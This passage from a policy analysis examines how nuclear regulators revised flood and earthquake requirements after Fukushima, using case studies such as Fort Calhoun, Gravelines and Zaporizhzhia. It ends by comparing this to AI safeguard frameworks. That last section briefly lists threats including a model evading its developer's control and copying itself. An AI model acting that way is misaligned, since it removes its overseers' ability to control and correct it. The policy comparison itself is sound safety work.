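where $i$ is the rainfall rate in metres per second, $A$ the area of the site in square metres and $W$ the width in metres over which the water can escape. Take an imaginary site of 20 hectares with a 60-metre outlet. An old design rainfall of 150 millimetres an hour gives a depth of 19 centimetres, and a new one of 450 millimetres gives 39. If the door sills are 30 centimetres high, the old calculation shows a dry plant and the new one shows water coming in.

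Dam failures are harder to estimate. *Issue 204*, an NRC staff analysis, explains that the estimate depends on how likely a dam is to fail, how it is built and maintained, how much water it holds and the terrain below it.

To estimate earthquake hazard, engineers combine a source model of where and how often earthquakes start with models of how shaking weakens with distance and how the ground under the plant amplifies it. The NRC began re-examining the source model for the central and eastern United States in 2005. With the Department of Energy and the industry's Electric Power Research Institute, it developed a new one, which appeared in January 2012. Fukushima therefore had little to do with the higher earthquake estimates, although the accident gave the NRC a reason to make every operator use them.

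Engineers compare the recalculated shaking with that of the design earthquake at each frequency. Shaking at 1 to 10 cycles per second matters most for buildings and other structures. Faster shaking does them less harm, but it can make the contacts in electrical relays chatter, which may switch equipment on or off at the wrong moment.

Where the recalculated shaking was well above the design level, operators had to do a seismic probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which combines the frequency of each level of shaking with the chance that it damages the core. Suppose moderate shaking comes once in 5,000 years and has a 0.5% chance of damaging the core, while severe shaking comes once in 50,000 years and has a 20% chance. Moderate earthquakes would cause an average of one core-damage accident per million years, and severe ones would cause four. A comparison with the design earthquake alone would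 miss the greater risk from severe earthquakes, because it doesn't show how the plant behaves far above the design level.

### How many plants exceeded their design basis

The table draws on four NRC documents: *Treatment of Reevaluated Flood Hazard Information* (2019), *Treatment of Reevaluated Seismic Hazard Information* (2019), a staff discussion paper (2019), and the final summary, *Post Fukushima Flooding and Seismic Hazard Reevaluation Status* (2021).

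| Sites | Floods | Earthquakes |
|---|---|---|
| In the 2019 letters | 58 | 59 |
| With a new hazard above the design basis | At least 51 | 38 (at 1–10 cycles per second) |
| That did the most detailed study | 6 | 15 |
| Closed by mid-2019 with no further action | 47 | 47 |
| Still under review or awaited in mid-2019 | 8 | 9 |
| Postponed because the plant was due to close | 3 | 3 |

The Union of Concerned Scientists claimed that roughly two-thirds of US plants faced floods beyond their original design. Two-thirds is close to the figure for earthquakes, 64%, but the NRC put the share for floods higher, at 51 of 58 sites (88%). Only six sites had every kind of flood within the design basis. A site counts as exceeding its design basis if a single kind of flood does so by any amount, so the 88% shows how widespread the outdated estimates were but is a poor measure of danger.

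The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Guts a Critical Safety Regulation* (2019) also says that the new flood height for intense rain at the Palisades plant in Michigan is more than 25 feet above the level in the original design. The NRC's summary letters list no flood heights, so this figure can't be checked against them. But a foot or two of rain cannot pond 25 feet deep on open ground, so the figure probably compares water levels at two parts of the site that stand at different heights. It should not be read as the depth of water around the reactor.

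The letters also do not list how far the recalculated earthquakes exceeded the design earthquakes. The operators' initial quick checks give a rough idea of the range, since they tested key cooling equipment against shaking of up to twice the design earthquake.

In August 2011 an earthquake in Virginia shook the North Anna plant harder than its design basis allowed for, but NRC engineers Li and Manoly (2012) report no significant damage to its structures or equipment. They still wanted the hazards recalculated, because North Anna's result does not show how much margin other plants have.

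In May 2014 the NRC told 21 sites in the central and eastern states to analyse their earthquake risk in depth, ten by June 2017 and the rest by the end of 2019, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NRC Issues Priority List for Earthquake Risk Analysis* (2014). In the end, 15 US sites completed a seismic PRA.

Most of the upgrades were modest. Some operators strengthened cooling equipment after the quick earthquake checks, and others dealt with relays that might chatter. The owner of Turkey Point, on the Florida coast, promised to add margin against storm surge and to change the manholes and cable conduits that could let in rainwater. The operator of Comanche Peak, in Texas, promised new procedures and further analysis.

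### Point Beach and Oconee

At Point Beach, a plant in Wisconsin, the recalculated rain flood exceeded the design basis. The operator first planned to rely on FLEX, with crews working around a flooded site. It also promised to protect the exhaust stacks of the emergency diesels in one set of the plant's safety equipment, so that the plant would keep its AC power during the flood. After the operator finished this work in November 2017, NRC staff concluded that the plant could withstand the recalculated flood without FLEX, and closed the case.

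The NRC does not give the water levels in its account, but the choice is the same as at the imaginary site, where 39 centimetres of water reaches a 30-centimetre sill. The operator can let the water in and plan to cope, or spend a little to keep it out. Keeping it out is usually better because it leaves the portable equipment in reserve.

Oconee in South Carolina had a larger problem, the possible failure of a dam upstream. Its owner, Duke Energy, spent two years on a flood analysis and submitted it in 2010, before the Fukushima accident. That year the NRC put Duke's commitments in a formal letter and inspected temporary measures. Duke submitted a new analysis in 2013 and a revision in 2015, and built new or stronger flood walls. The NRC accepted the result in 2016, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NRC Agrees Modifications to South Carolina Nuclear Plant Adequate If Dam Fails*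 (2016). The process took about eight years, even though Duke and the NRC agreed early on that there was a problem to fix.

### What the final rule left out

NRC staff sent the commissioners a draft rule in December 2016. McCree (2016) described its contents to them in *Draft Final Rule*. The commissioners approved a shorter version on 24 January 2019, and it took effect that September as section 50.155 of the NRC's regulations.

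| Subject | Draft of 2016 | Final rule of 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Coping with a loss of all alternating-current power | Required | Required |
| Instruments for the water level in fuel pools | Required | Required |
| Plans for large fires and explosions | Required | Required |
| Recalculated floods and earthquakes | Plans for using the equipment must address them | No duty; equipment needs protection only at the design-basis level |
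| Training | Required, by a set method | Required in general terms |
| Drills | First within four years, then every eight | Guidance only |
| Staffing and communications | Required | Guidance only |
| Links with the emergency operating procedures | Required | Guidance only |

The NRC's draft *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events*, in a copy with Commissioner Stephen Burns's edits, estimates a one-time cost of about $128 million, mostly for dealing with the recalculated hazards. The final rule costs about $7 million. The $121 million difference is around 3% of the $4 billion the industry had already spent after Fukushima, although the staff warned that stronger protection could cost some operators much more.

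Two NRC staff members formally objected to the draft, saying that plants should also have to assume the loss of battery power, as happened at Fukushima. The NRC replied that existing guidance on manual operation and portable meters already dealt with this. It conceded in the notice of the final rule, *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019), that many sensors need more specialised equipment than an ordinary meter.

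### The argument over the backfit test

The vote followed party lines, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Divided NRC Approves Post Fukushima Nuclear Safety Rule*. Republicans Chairman Kristine Svinicki and Commissioners Annie Caputo and David Wright formed the majority, and Democrats Burns and Jeff Baran dissented.

The majority's reasoning appears in the notice of the rule and in *Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, 2019), the commission secretary's record of the decision.

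1. A backfit must be necessary for adequate protection or bring a substantial gain in safety that justifies its cost.
2. Adequate protection does not require existing plants to withstand more than the floods and earthquakes in their design bases. Those levels already include a margin above the worst recorded events, whereas the new figures come from cautious methods meant for new plants.
3. The 2012 order already provides adequate protection in an event beyond the design basis. Operators follow the guidance on drills, staffing and communications, so turning it into law would add little safety.
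4. If a particular plant proves vulnerable, the NRC can still order changes there.

Baran argued against the decision in a letter to senators, which the NRC (2019) released. He called the decision a "complete U-turn".

1. The commissioners had found repeatedly and unanimously that adequate protection required updated standards for the recalculated hazards. If so, the cost test does not apply.
2. Portable equipment is the most important US safety improvement since Fukushima, but it helps only if it survives the event and crews know how to use it.
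3. Operators now know which floods and earthquakes to expect, and climate change will make some of the old estimates worse.
4. Changes at individual plants were always a separate programme, so they cannot replace a duty that applies to all.

The two sides disagreed most sharply about what the commissioners had already decided. Burns noted that in March 2015 they had approved a staff recommendation that operators account for the new flood levels in their plans for using the equipment. The staff concluded from this that the duty was part of the 2012 order and therefore not a new backfit. The majority replied that internal instructions to staff are not a proper way to impose duties on operators. That is a fair point about procedure, but the 2015 decision is still good evidence of what the commissioners then thought safety required. The majority did not identify any discovery since 2015 that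 made the old flood levels more credible.

The majority's point about cautious methods is also partly right. A hazard level chosen for a new plant may be higher than an existing plant needs, and the commissioners had asked for more realistic analysis in 2015. This supports using a somewhat lower figure than the recalculated one, but it is a poor reason to return to the original design basis, because the portable equipment exists for events that exceed that basis.

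An example with invented numbers shows the difficulty. Suppose a plant's generators flood at 6 metres, which the water reaches once in 2,000 years, and the portable equipment meant to replace them floods at 6.2 metres, which the water reaches once in 2,500 years. Four out of five floods that disable the generators then also disable the portable equipment. If the operator moves that equipment to 7 metres, which the water reaches once in 20,000 years, only one in ten does. Baran and Burns had the better argument on the engineering question, at least for floods. Their case is weaker for earthquakes, because equipment tends to survive shaking well above its design level.

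Drills matter too, because the calculated benefit of FLEX at Duane Arnold depended heavily on how well the crew performed. But the requirement that the majority removed was already weak. It called for a drill every eight years, so if a plant has five shift crews and each drill involves one of them, each crew would practice once in 40 years. Some commenters had asked for drills every year or two, but the staff had refused.

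### How the plant-by-plant reviews ended

When the majority dropped the duty to protect portable equipment against the new flood levels, it relied on plant-by-plant reviews to catch any serious problem. But those reviews had been designed on the assumption that the rule would require this protection. In 2015 the commissioners had told the staff, when judging individual plants, to take into account that operators were protecting their equipment in this way.

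Within weeks, NRC staff noticed that some operators had described useful changes in their flood studies without formally promising to make them, because they expected the rule to require the changes anyway. In February 2019 the staff listed 21 sites where it needed to find out what the operators intended. By August it had cleared all of them, after the operators made formal promises, showed that the work was complete, or supplied new analysis.

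Most of the portable equipment is probably better protected against floods than the rule requires. Most of the operators whose plans the staff reviewed had shown that the new hazard did not affect those plans, or had made or promised the necessary changes. Baran's statement that the rule lets operators ignore the new hazards is legally accurate but overstates what happened at the plants.

The remaining weakness is that a promise binds an operator less than a rule does. Under the industry's procedure, an operator can change a promise on its own and then inform the NRC. If the work is already complete, the operator only has to mention the change briefly in a later summary report. NRC staff can reopen a case if a change worries them, but only if they notice the change.

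By January 2021 the NRC had finished reviewing every study it had received. Indian Point in New York and Palisades had postponed their remaining work because both were due to close by 2022. The NRC allowed such delays on the condition that an owner who kept a plant running would be expected to complete the studies. Palisades did close in 2022, but in 2025 the NRC allowed its new owner to operate it again, so the condition now has a practical effect there.

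### How the NRC looks for new hazards now

The 2011 task force had also recommended a rule requiring operators to confirm their flood and earthquake hazards every ten years. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, petitioned for such a rule, but the NRC rejected the petition two weeks after the 2019 vote, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NRC Rejects Petition on Nuclear Plant Safety Assessments* (2019).

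Instead, NRC specialists themselves watch for new data and research on natural hazards. They add each finding to what they already have on a site and judge whether the combined change could matter for safety. If it could, they refer the issue to another part of the agency, which may start research, ask operators for information or order changes. Combining the findings is useful because a series of small increases might otherwise go unnoticed. The process excludes man-made hazards, such as a new pipeline near a plant, which the NRC handles under its existing procedures.

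This is cheaper than a ten-yearly review and can allow a faster response. It also puts the work on a small group of regulators. Unlike a US operator, a French operator has to re-examine its own site every ten years, whether or not anyone suspects a problem.

*Process for the Ongoing Assessment of Natural Hazards Information Periodic Report* (Martinez Navedo, June 2025) contains the latest results. NRC staff are recalculating earthquake hazards in the central and eastern states again, using a newer model of how shaking spreads. They had sent results to eight sites by the end of 2024 and planned to send them to five more in 2025. They also examined three recent events: extreme rain at the Perry plant in Ohio, Hurricane Helene's storm surge near a closed plant in Florida, and a small earthquake in Texas. Nothing they assessed during the reporting period led them to propose regulatory action.

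The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit body, reported in April 2024 that the NRC did not use climate projections in its safety reviews and had not fully developed its process for tracking hazards. The NRC replied that the safety margins in its rules cover "any plausible combination" of present and future natural hazards, and pointed out that the auditors had not considered the height of each plant or its flood defences. The criticism about plant height and defences is fair, but the claim about safety margins is hard to reconcile with the NRC's own finding that at least 51 of 58 sites had a flood hazard above their design basis, even if cautious methods explain part of that number.

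The process was still in use in February 2026. In July 2026, the NRC proposed legal definitions that would be optional for existing plants, so they would not require operators to update old flood levels.

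## Did the revisions prepare for disasters in general or for the last one?

The table sorts the main revisions by whether they would help only in a repeat of the event that prompted them or in an accident with any cause. It leaves out the NRC's category for rare events, which the commissioners rejected, and the definitions proposed in July 2026, which would be optional for existing plants.

| Revision | Cause it covers | Function it protects | Does it depend on a listed hazard? | Class |
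|---|---|---|---|---|
| France: flood review, watertight areas, 2013 guide | Floods from every source the review found | Power and cooling, by keeping water out | Yes | Mixed |
| France: reserves of water, fuel and oil, reviewed in 2008 | Any external hazard | Power and cooling | No | General |
| France: hardened core and rapid-response force | Any long loss of power or cooling | Power, cooling and containment | Yes, for the strength of the equipment | Mixed |
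| EU: margins in the stress tests | Earthquakes, floods, extreme weather | All basic safety functions | Yes | Event-specific |
| EU: stress-test analysis of lost power and cooling | Any | Power and cooling | No | General |
| EU: ten-yearly reassessments and topical peer reviews | Whatever subject the reviewers choose | All | No | General |
| US: recalculated hazards | Floods and earthquakes | All | Yes | Event-specific |
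| US: FLEX and the 2019 rule | Any loss of power and heat sink | Cooling and containment | Yes, for storage | Mixed |
| US: continuing watch for new hazard data | Natural hazards | All | Yes | Mixed |
| Japan: sea walls ordered in 2011 | Tsunamis | Power and cooling, by keeping water out | Yes | Event-specific |
| Japan: wider hazard list of 2013 | Tsunamis, earthquakes, tornadoes, volcanoes, fires, internal floods | All | Yes | Mixed |
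| Japan: mobile equipment and backup control facilities | Any loss of power or cooling, and aircraft crashes | Cooling and containment | Yes, for storage and strength | Mixed |
| Japan: compulsory backfit | Any hazard that someone has identified | All | No fixed list | General |

### The hard cases

Portable and hardened equipment was the hardest to classify. It prepares a plant for disasters in general, because a pump can cool fuel whatever disabled the previous pump. But it also has to survive the event, and engineers used a list of hazards to decide how strong its storage buildings should be. The storm at Duane Arnold supports both readings, since the portable equipment survived but one of the storage buildings was damaged.

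The French flood review is a mixed case because engineers applied a general method only to water. They could have used the same method to search for threats from heat, ice or smoke.

Most countries skipped the part of the stress tests' margin calculations that raises the assumed water level until something fails. That step is a good way to find cliff edges, so the calculations could also count as mixed, but the table classifies what countries did. The US recalculations are harder to classify. They went well beyond a repeat of the tsunami, since the problem at most US plants was rain on the site, which played no part at Fukushima. But the NRC picked floods and earthquakes because of Fukushima and did not use the project to look for other hazards.

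Someone else might reasonably classify two or three of these rows differently. The overall pattern is harder to dispute, with the work on hazards mostly following the last event and the work on lost power and cooling mostly not. Three of the four general revisions are an analysis, a review process and a legal power. Only the fourth, the French reserves, gives a crew something physical to use during an accident.

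### Cruas and Fessenheim, 2009

On 1 December 2009, plant debris from the Rhône blocked the water intake of Unit 4 at Cruas, in southern France. The other three units were unaffected because they stand further downstream, according to World Nuclear News' *Storm shutdown at Cruas*. Each reactor has two independent circuits, or trains, that cool its safety equipment. EDF shut the reactor down at 7.30 p.m. after losing the first train, switched to the second, and found that it had failed too. IRSN's *Perte de refroidissement du réacteur n°4 de la centrale nucléaire de Cruas* (2009) describes this as the first time that both trains had failed together.

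The operators had a procedure for exactly this loss, which was to use the water reserve of the fuel pools' cooling circuit as a backup heat sink. The steam generators kept cooling the core throughout. The reactor reached a safe state at 2.30 a.m., and by 5.30 a.m. staff had cleaned the filters and heat exchangers and restored both trains.

The review after the Blayais flood had already found that debris could clog the intakes at every French site, and a similar incident had happened at Cruas itself on 2 December 2003, but knowing about the hazard did not prevent it from happening again. The procedure helped, but IRSN traces it to lessons from earlier incidents and to probabilistic studies that began in the 1980s. Cruas is therefore good evidence for preparing to lose a function, though little of that preparation came from Blayais and none from Fukushima.

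Less than four weeks later, a filter drum broke at Fessenheim, in Alsace, when staff restarted a pump, and debris gradually clogged the heat exchangers of both trains. EDF again applied the procedure planned for such a loss, IRSN (2009) reported. This time the failure had started inside the plant, but the operators had to respond in the same way.

Before Cruas, French reactors had run for roughly 1,400 reactor-years without losing both trains. By the formula for events that have not yet happened, that record was compatible with a frequency as high as 1 in 470 per reactor-year, or one loss every eight years across 58 reactors.

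### Fort Calhoun, 2011

In September 2009, NRC inspectors asked the staff of Fort Calhoun, a one-reactor plant on the Missouri River in Nebraska, to demonstrate their flood plan, which was to stack sandbags on top of the installed floodgates. The staff could not do it because the tops of the gates were too narrow to hold enough bags against four feet of water, according to *Closure Memorandum* (Robles, 2012), an internal NRC review. An NRC official told Nuclear Engineering International that the plant did not have enough sand either. The NRC gave the failure a Yellow rating, its second most serious grade, and the owner bought pumps, arranged a supply of sand and made new flood barriers.

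The river rose in June 2011, three months after Fukushima.

| Feet above sea level | What the level means at Fort Calhoun |
|---|---|
| 1,004 | Approximate ground level of the plant |
| 1,007 | Peak of the 2011 flood |
| 1,009 | The licence requires the reactor to be shut down |
| 1,010 | Above this, with the old defences, the NRC calculated that core damage was certain |
| 1,014 | Design-basis flood |

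According to *The NRC In Action* (Lochbaum, 2011), the owner disputed the NRC's calculation and put the chance of core damage at 19% to 24%. Even the owner's estimate is alarming for a flood within the design basis.

The flood never reached the part of the defences that the inspectors had found inadequate. Sandbags that had to hold back four feet of water below the 1,014-foot mark would have started at about 1,010 feet, and the river stopped three feet lower. The extra pumps may have been useful, but the water levels do not support the claim that the inspectors saved the plant. Lochbaum, who worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists and was usually a critic of the NRC, praised the agency while the flood was still under way but was careful not to claim that it had prevented an accident.

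Fire did more damage to the safety systems than the river did. On 7 June a badly fitted circuit breaker burned out, and its smoke conducted enough electricity to cause a short circuit past an open switch. That cut power on the other train, which should have been independent. NRC's *Fort Calhoun Station* (2012) reports that the plant lost six of its nine safety-related 480-volt supplies, and that staff had noticed an acrid smell in the room for three days without finding the source. It also reports that the used-fuel pool lost cooling for about 90 minutes and warmed by 3°F. At that rate, a pool that started at 90°F would take about 60 hours to boil.

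The fire was unrelated to the flood, but a long flood leaves more time for such a coincidence. The plant's flood notification lasted 84 days (World Nuclear News' *Flood alert lifted at Fort Calhoun* (2011)). If a plant has a serious electrical fire once in 50 years, the chance of one starting during an 84-day flood is about 1 in 200. For a storm that lasts a day, it is about 1 in 18,000. Lists of hazard combinations tend to concentrate on hazards with a shared cause, and can miss unrelated hazards that coincide because one of them lasts a long time.

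On 26 June workers punctured a 2,000-foot water-filled barrier, and river water surrounded the main buildings and transformers. Operators switched to the emergency diesel generators as a precaution. The rules did not require the barrier, and the buildings' own flood protection held, according to NRC (2011).

At Fort Calhoun the cause was therefore on the list, the plant's own equipment covered the lost function, and the reactor had been shut for refuelling since April. FLEX did not exist yet. An inspector had helped beforehand by asking to see a plan work, which is a different kind of improvement from any in the table.

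Robles also noted that no NRC rule explicitly required operators to check whether studies by outside bodies, such as the Army engineers who manage the river's dams, raised a safety concern at their site. TEPCO had similarly left a government earthquake forecast unexamined for six years. The NRC now monitors new hazard data itself, which partly fills the gap in its rules.

### Zaporizhzhia since 2022

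Russian forces seized the six-reactor Zaporizhzhia plant in southern Ukraine in March 2022. It no longer generates electricity, but it still needs power to cool its fuel. On 25 November 2026 it lost outside power for the 28th time since the invasion began, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026). Its main power line had been out of service since March, as Xinhua's *Ceasefire begins to restore external power supply to Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant* (2026) reports, so the plant depended on its one remaining line.

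Four of the plant's 19 emergency diesels started. To save fuel, staff stopped two of them, turned off the heating and shut down all the pumps that remove heat from the reactors. They kept cooling pumps running at only two of the fuel pools and planned to restart the others from time to time as the water warmed. Power returned on 5 December, after the IAEA had negotiated a ninth local ceasefire for repairs (New Vision's *Russia says power to Ukraine nuclear plant restored after truce* (2026)). An outage that ended that September had lasted 18 days (World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia reconnected to external power after 18 days* (2026)).

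None of the lists in the table included war. The stress tests, in which Ukraine took part, excluded it. FLEX also assumes that nobody is attacking the plant and that outside suppliers can deliver fuel continuously after 72 hours. Eighteen days is six times that long. According to Xinhua's *9th local ceasefire takes effect at Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, repairs completed* (2026), a delivery of 100 tonnes of diesel around 1 December was the first since March.

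The original design did provide for a loss of grid power, though. Every reactor has diesel generators because its designers expected the grid to fail sometimes, and the plant has relied on them in all 28 outages. The generators were not added in response to Fukushima. Because they have kept working, the outages provide little evidence of how any newer mobile equipment would perform.

Lucky timing has also helped the plant. All six reactors stopped generating in 2022, so the fuel in each probably gives off well under a megawatt, a small fraction of its heat in the first days after shutdown. Staff can switch pumps off for hours, which they could not do soon after a shutdown at full power. But repeated outages increase the risk. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance that every diesel failed in a given outage, the chance of this happening at least once in 28 outages would be about 2.8%.

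In June 2023 the destruction of the Kakhovka dam drained the reservoir that supplied the Zaporizhzhia plant with water. The French and US flood lists include dam failure, but as a wave from a dam upstream. The Kakhovka dam was downstream, so its failure reduced the plant's water supply. The plant's separate cooling pond held, and workers drilled wells to top it up. That was enough for the six reactors, which were already shut down. The wells in France's hardened core serve the same purpose, but EDF installs them before an emergency.

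Drought, like war, can leave a plant short of cooling water. Record-low levels on the Danube closed both reactors at Cernavoda, in Romania, in July and August 2026, and forced the Paks plant in Hungary to reduce power, according to Nuclear News' *Cernavoda, Paks, Gravelines plants suffer as European heat wave impacts water sources* (2026). These reductions were controlled and came with plenty of notice, so they were much less dangerous than a sudden loss of water. But the reviews after Blayais and Fukushima focused mainly on floods, and a drought can affect every plant on a river at once.

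### Gravelines, 2025 and 2026

On the night of 10 August 2025, jellyfish clogged the seawater filters at Gravelines, on the northern French coast, and four reactors shut down. EDF called their presence "massive and unforeseeable" (Jochecová, 2025, *Jellyfish invasion shuts down French nuclear reactors*).

That description fits the night better than the hazard, because jellyfish had already shut down reactors at Torness in Scotland in 2011 and at Oskarshamn in Sweden in 2013. EDF also had an alert procedure at Gravelines for anything that might clog the intakes. ASNR's *Lettre de suite de l’inspection réactive du 13 août 2025* (2025) explains why the procedure gave so little warning. The plant's forecasting concentrated on sea gooseberries, small jelly-like animals that had clogged the intakes before. Staff watched for jellyfish only when the opportunity arose, and not during the season when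 jellyfish are most numerous. This is probably the clearest case in the record of preparing for the last event.

The inspectors also found fault with one of the signals for operators to start shutting a reactor down, the loss of both its main circulation pumps. Losing both pumps triggers the automatic shutdown almost at once, so the operators had no time to act first.

None of this endangered the fuel. The automatic shutdowns worked, the operators followed their incident procedures, and the plant kept its safety functions without needing the hardened core. But the event put unusual strain on the pumps, filters and heat exchangers, including some in the safety-related water circuit. The inspectors also found one filter drum fouled by a leak in its washing system that the plant already knew about.

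Exactly a year later, on 10 August 2026, jellyfish shut three of the reactors again and halved the power of a fourth. Another swarm later that month closed three more almost as soon as one of them had restarted, Nuclear Engineering International reports. By then EDF had seven boats scooping up jellyfish around the clock and a system for tracking large swarms. Both measures deal only with jellyfish, and evidently they are not enough. ASNR made a broader request, for a survey of all the marine life that might block the intakes and suitable monitoring for each kind. The two reactors planned for the site go further, with a separate intake channel and slower suction, which should reduce clogging by many kinds of floating matter.

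### The argument that regulators prepare for the last disaster

1. After an accident, people study and repair the cause they have just seen.
2. The next serious event will probably have a different cause.
3. Protection against one cause does little against another.
4. Revisions after an accident therefore leave plants almost as exposed to the next event as they were before.

The revisions largely prepared for the hazard that had caused the last problem. NISA ordered sea walls within weeks of a tsunami, and the staff at Gravelines watched for the animal that had caused trouble before. Research on other industries suggests why. *Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) found that organisations that launch rockets into orbit learned more from failures than from successes and forgot those lessons more slowly. Near misses are less effective lessons because they can look like successes. In *How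 Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), people decided whether to drive a simulated Mars rover despite the threat of a storm, and those who knew of earlier near misses were more willing to take the risk. TEPCO's response to Blayais fits this pattern, although one company's decision is weak evidence for a general tendency.

The French incident record helps with the second premise. Global Chance's *1986-2006*, published by a French association critical of nuclear power, reproduces a list of 18 significant events that independent experts chose from material supplied by IRSN. Better flood protection would have helped with one of them, the Blayais flood. Only two others began outside the plant: ice at Chinon in 1987, and silt in Chinon's intake canal in 2005, which could have left four reactors without their heat sink. The other 15 included wrong screws,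 faulty cables, fires and operators' mistakes.

The experts picked these events for their significance, so the proportions are only a rough guide. Repeat events are also common. Debris blocked the intake at Cruas in 2003 and again in 2009, and jellyfish returned to Gravelines after a year. A cause that has appeared once deserves more attention than an average one, even if the next event is more likely to have a different cause.

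The third premise is the weakest, because it holds for sea walls but not for anything that restores a lost function. The operators at Cruas and Fessenheim could respond in much the same way, although the causes were different. At Zaporizhzhia, diesel generators meant for ordinary grid failures have also been enough during a war, at least while fuel lasted and the reactors were cool. The conclusion is therefore about right for the hazard revisions but too pessimistic for those that deal with power and cooling.

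Some evidence suggests that regulators could learn more from a variety of incidents than from repeated study of one disaster. Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, found that US airlines whose earlier accidents and incidents had more varied causes went on to have fewer accidents, probably because the variety made them look beyond pilot error. The benefit appeared mainly at specialised airlines, so it may not carry over to nuclear operators.

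### The case for specific repair

The best reason to repair the last cause is that an event is strong evidence of an error in the hazard model. Suppose engineers are 90% confident in a model that puts water above the design level once in 10,000 years, and that if the model is wrong, the true figure is once in 100 years. Then the water exceeds the design level within 20 years of operation. The probability that the model is wrong rises from 10% to

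$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.182}{0.1 \times 0.182 + 0.9 \times 0.002} \approx 91\%$$

where 0.182 and 0.002 are the chances of such a flood in 20 years if the model is wrong or right. The expected frequency of another one rises from about once in 900 years to once in 110. If other plants use the same model, the result applies to them too. A regulator who ignored the cause of the last event because the next would be different would be discarding the best information available.

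General protection also has no natural stopping point. Engineers can always imagine a larger flood or a longer blackout, and any pump can be in the wrong place. A plant prepared for a 72-hour outage can face one of 18 days, and a siege can last longer still. The US task force's nexus test appealed partly because it gave reviewers a boundary. But regulators can set a boundary without taking it from the last accident. They can choose a coping time, or a target such as the French 1 in 10,000, and revise it openly. Measures that weren't prompted by an accident are also easier to drop, as the NRC's end date for the aircraft impact rule suggests.

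Preparing for a known hazard and preparing for disasters in general compete less than they appear to, because the value of each depends on what a plant already has. At a hypothetical plant, a known flood weakness would cause 20 core-damage accidents in 10,000 years, and all other causes together would cause five. For the same money, the operator could build a wall that stops 90% of the flood accidents, preventing 18, or buy a generator that prevents half of all accidents, or 12.5.

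| Choice | Accidents prevented per 10,000 years |
|---|---|
| First: build the wall | 18 |
| First: buy the generator | 12.5 |
| After the wall: raise it, stopping 90% of the remaining flood accidents | 1.8 |
| After the wall: buy the generator | 3.5 |

It is better to buy the wall first and then the generator. The numbers are invented, but the same order probably holds wherever an event has revealed a large weakness that is cheap to fix. If so, sea walls were a reasonable first response to Fukushima. Chubu Electric's decision to keep raising its wall at Hamaoka is harder to defend, unless the plant's other protection was already good.

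### How little the record can prove

No plant in the test cases used the new equipment in the kind of emergency it was designed for. The events at Cruas and Fort Calhoun happened before it existed. Gravelines never lost its safety functions, the diesels at Zaporizhzhia kept running, and the crew at Duane Arnold left the portable equipment in storage. The evidence for function-based preparation comes mainly from older procedures and from generators installed decades ago. Portable equipment seems likely to share their advantages, but crews must carry, connect and refuel it, and no real emergency has tested whether they can do so in time.

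The absence of another meltdown is also weak evidence that the revisions reduced the risk. The world's reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since the start of 2016, when much of the new US equipment was already in place. If core damage happened once in 5,000 reactor-years without the revisions, the chance of seeing none in that period would be 41%. Halving that frequency would raise the chance to 64%, only about one and a half times as high. It would take around 30,000 reactor-years without core damage, or some 70 years at the present number of reactors, for such a record to be 20 times as likely with the halved frequency as with the original one.

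It is also hard to tell whether an accident was prevented in any single case. Fort Calhoun has detailed water-level data, two competing risk calculations and an inspection record, but it is still unclear whether the repairs made any difference. The four cases are a small and uneven sample. All involve outside power or cooling water, the functions the revisions cover best, and none involves a failure of the control systems or a reactor that will not shut down.

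Timed drills and partial failures happen more often than accidents, so they could give an answer sooner. If crews connected the portable pumps within the planned time in all of 59 unannounced drills, we could be 95% confident that crews succeed at least 95% of the time under drill conditions. With one drill a year at each US site, reaching 59 would take little more than a year.

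## What follows for AI safeguard requirements

An AI developer's safeguards are the measures that keep its models from causing serious harm, such as training them to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring how people use them, limiting who gets access, and protecting the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. To decide how strong these measures must be, developers and regulators usually list threats and describe how capable a model must be before each one becomes serious. Like a design basis, this list can omit a threat or a combination of threats, or underestimate how severe a threat could be.

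### Who decides which threats count

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires every signatory to assess four threats: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. Signatories must also look for other threats to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and must consider serious incidents and near misses when they do so, including those involving similar models.

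This open search is the nearest AI counterpart to the French list of flood hazards. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that signatories repeat the assessment until every identified risk is acceptable. A threat that nobody identifies is never assessed, so a careless search would undermine every later step.

*California SB 53* (2025) has a closed list of threats, so adding one would take a new act. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evaded its developer's or user's control. Large developers must update their own safety frameworks every year, according to the law firm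 ZwillGen (2025). A state department must also give advice each year, but only on the definitions that decide which models and companies the law covers.

Companies can change their own lists much faster. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to the news site The Decoder, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the danger it poses is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and immediate or irreversible. Less understood dangers, such as a model copying itself, go into a separate research category.

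Requiring measurability makes sense because a company can't set a threshold for something it can't test. But a threat might be serious for some time before anyone has a good test for it. French engineers avoided a similar filter after Blayais by not considering frequency until their list of hazards was complete.

The last two documents in the comparison are Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). For Anthropic, the table lists the threats set out in its February 2026 rewrite of the policy.

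| Text | Threats it names | Who can add one | What prompts a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Four named threats, plus any that the provider finds | Each provider, for its own models | 12 months, or sooner after a serious incident, near miss or material change |
| California's SB 53 | Weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and crimes, evading control | The legislature | Nothing scheduled for the list itself |
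| Anthropic's policy | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage, automated research in sensitive fields | The company | Risk reports every three to six months |
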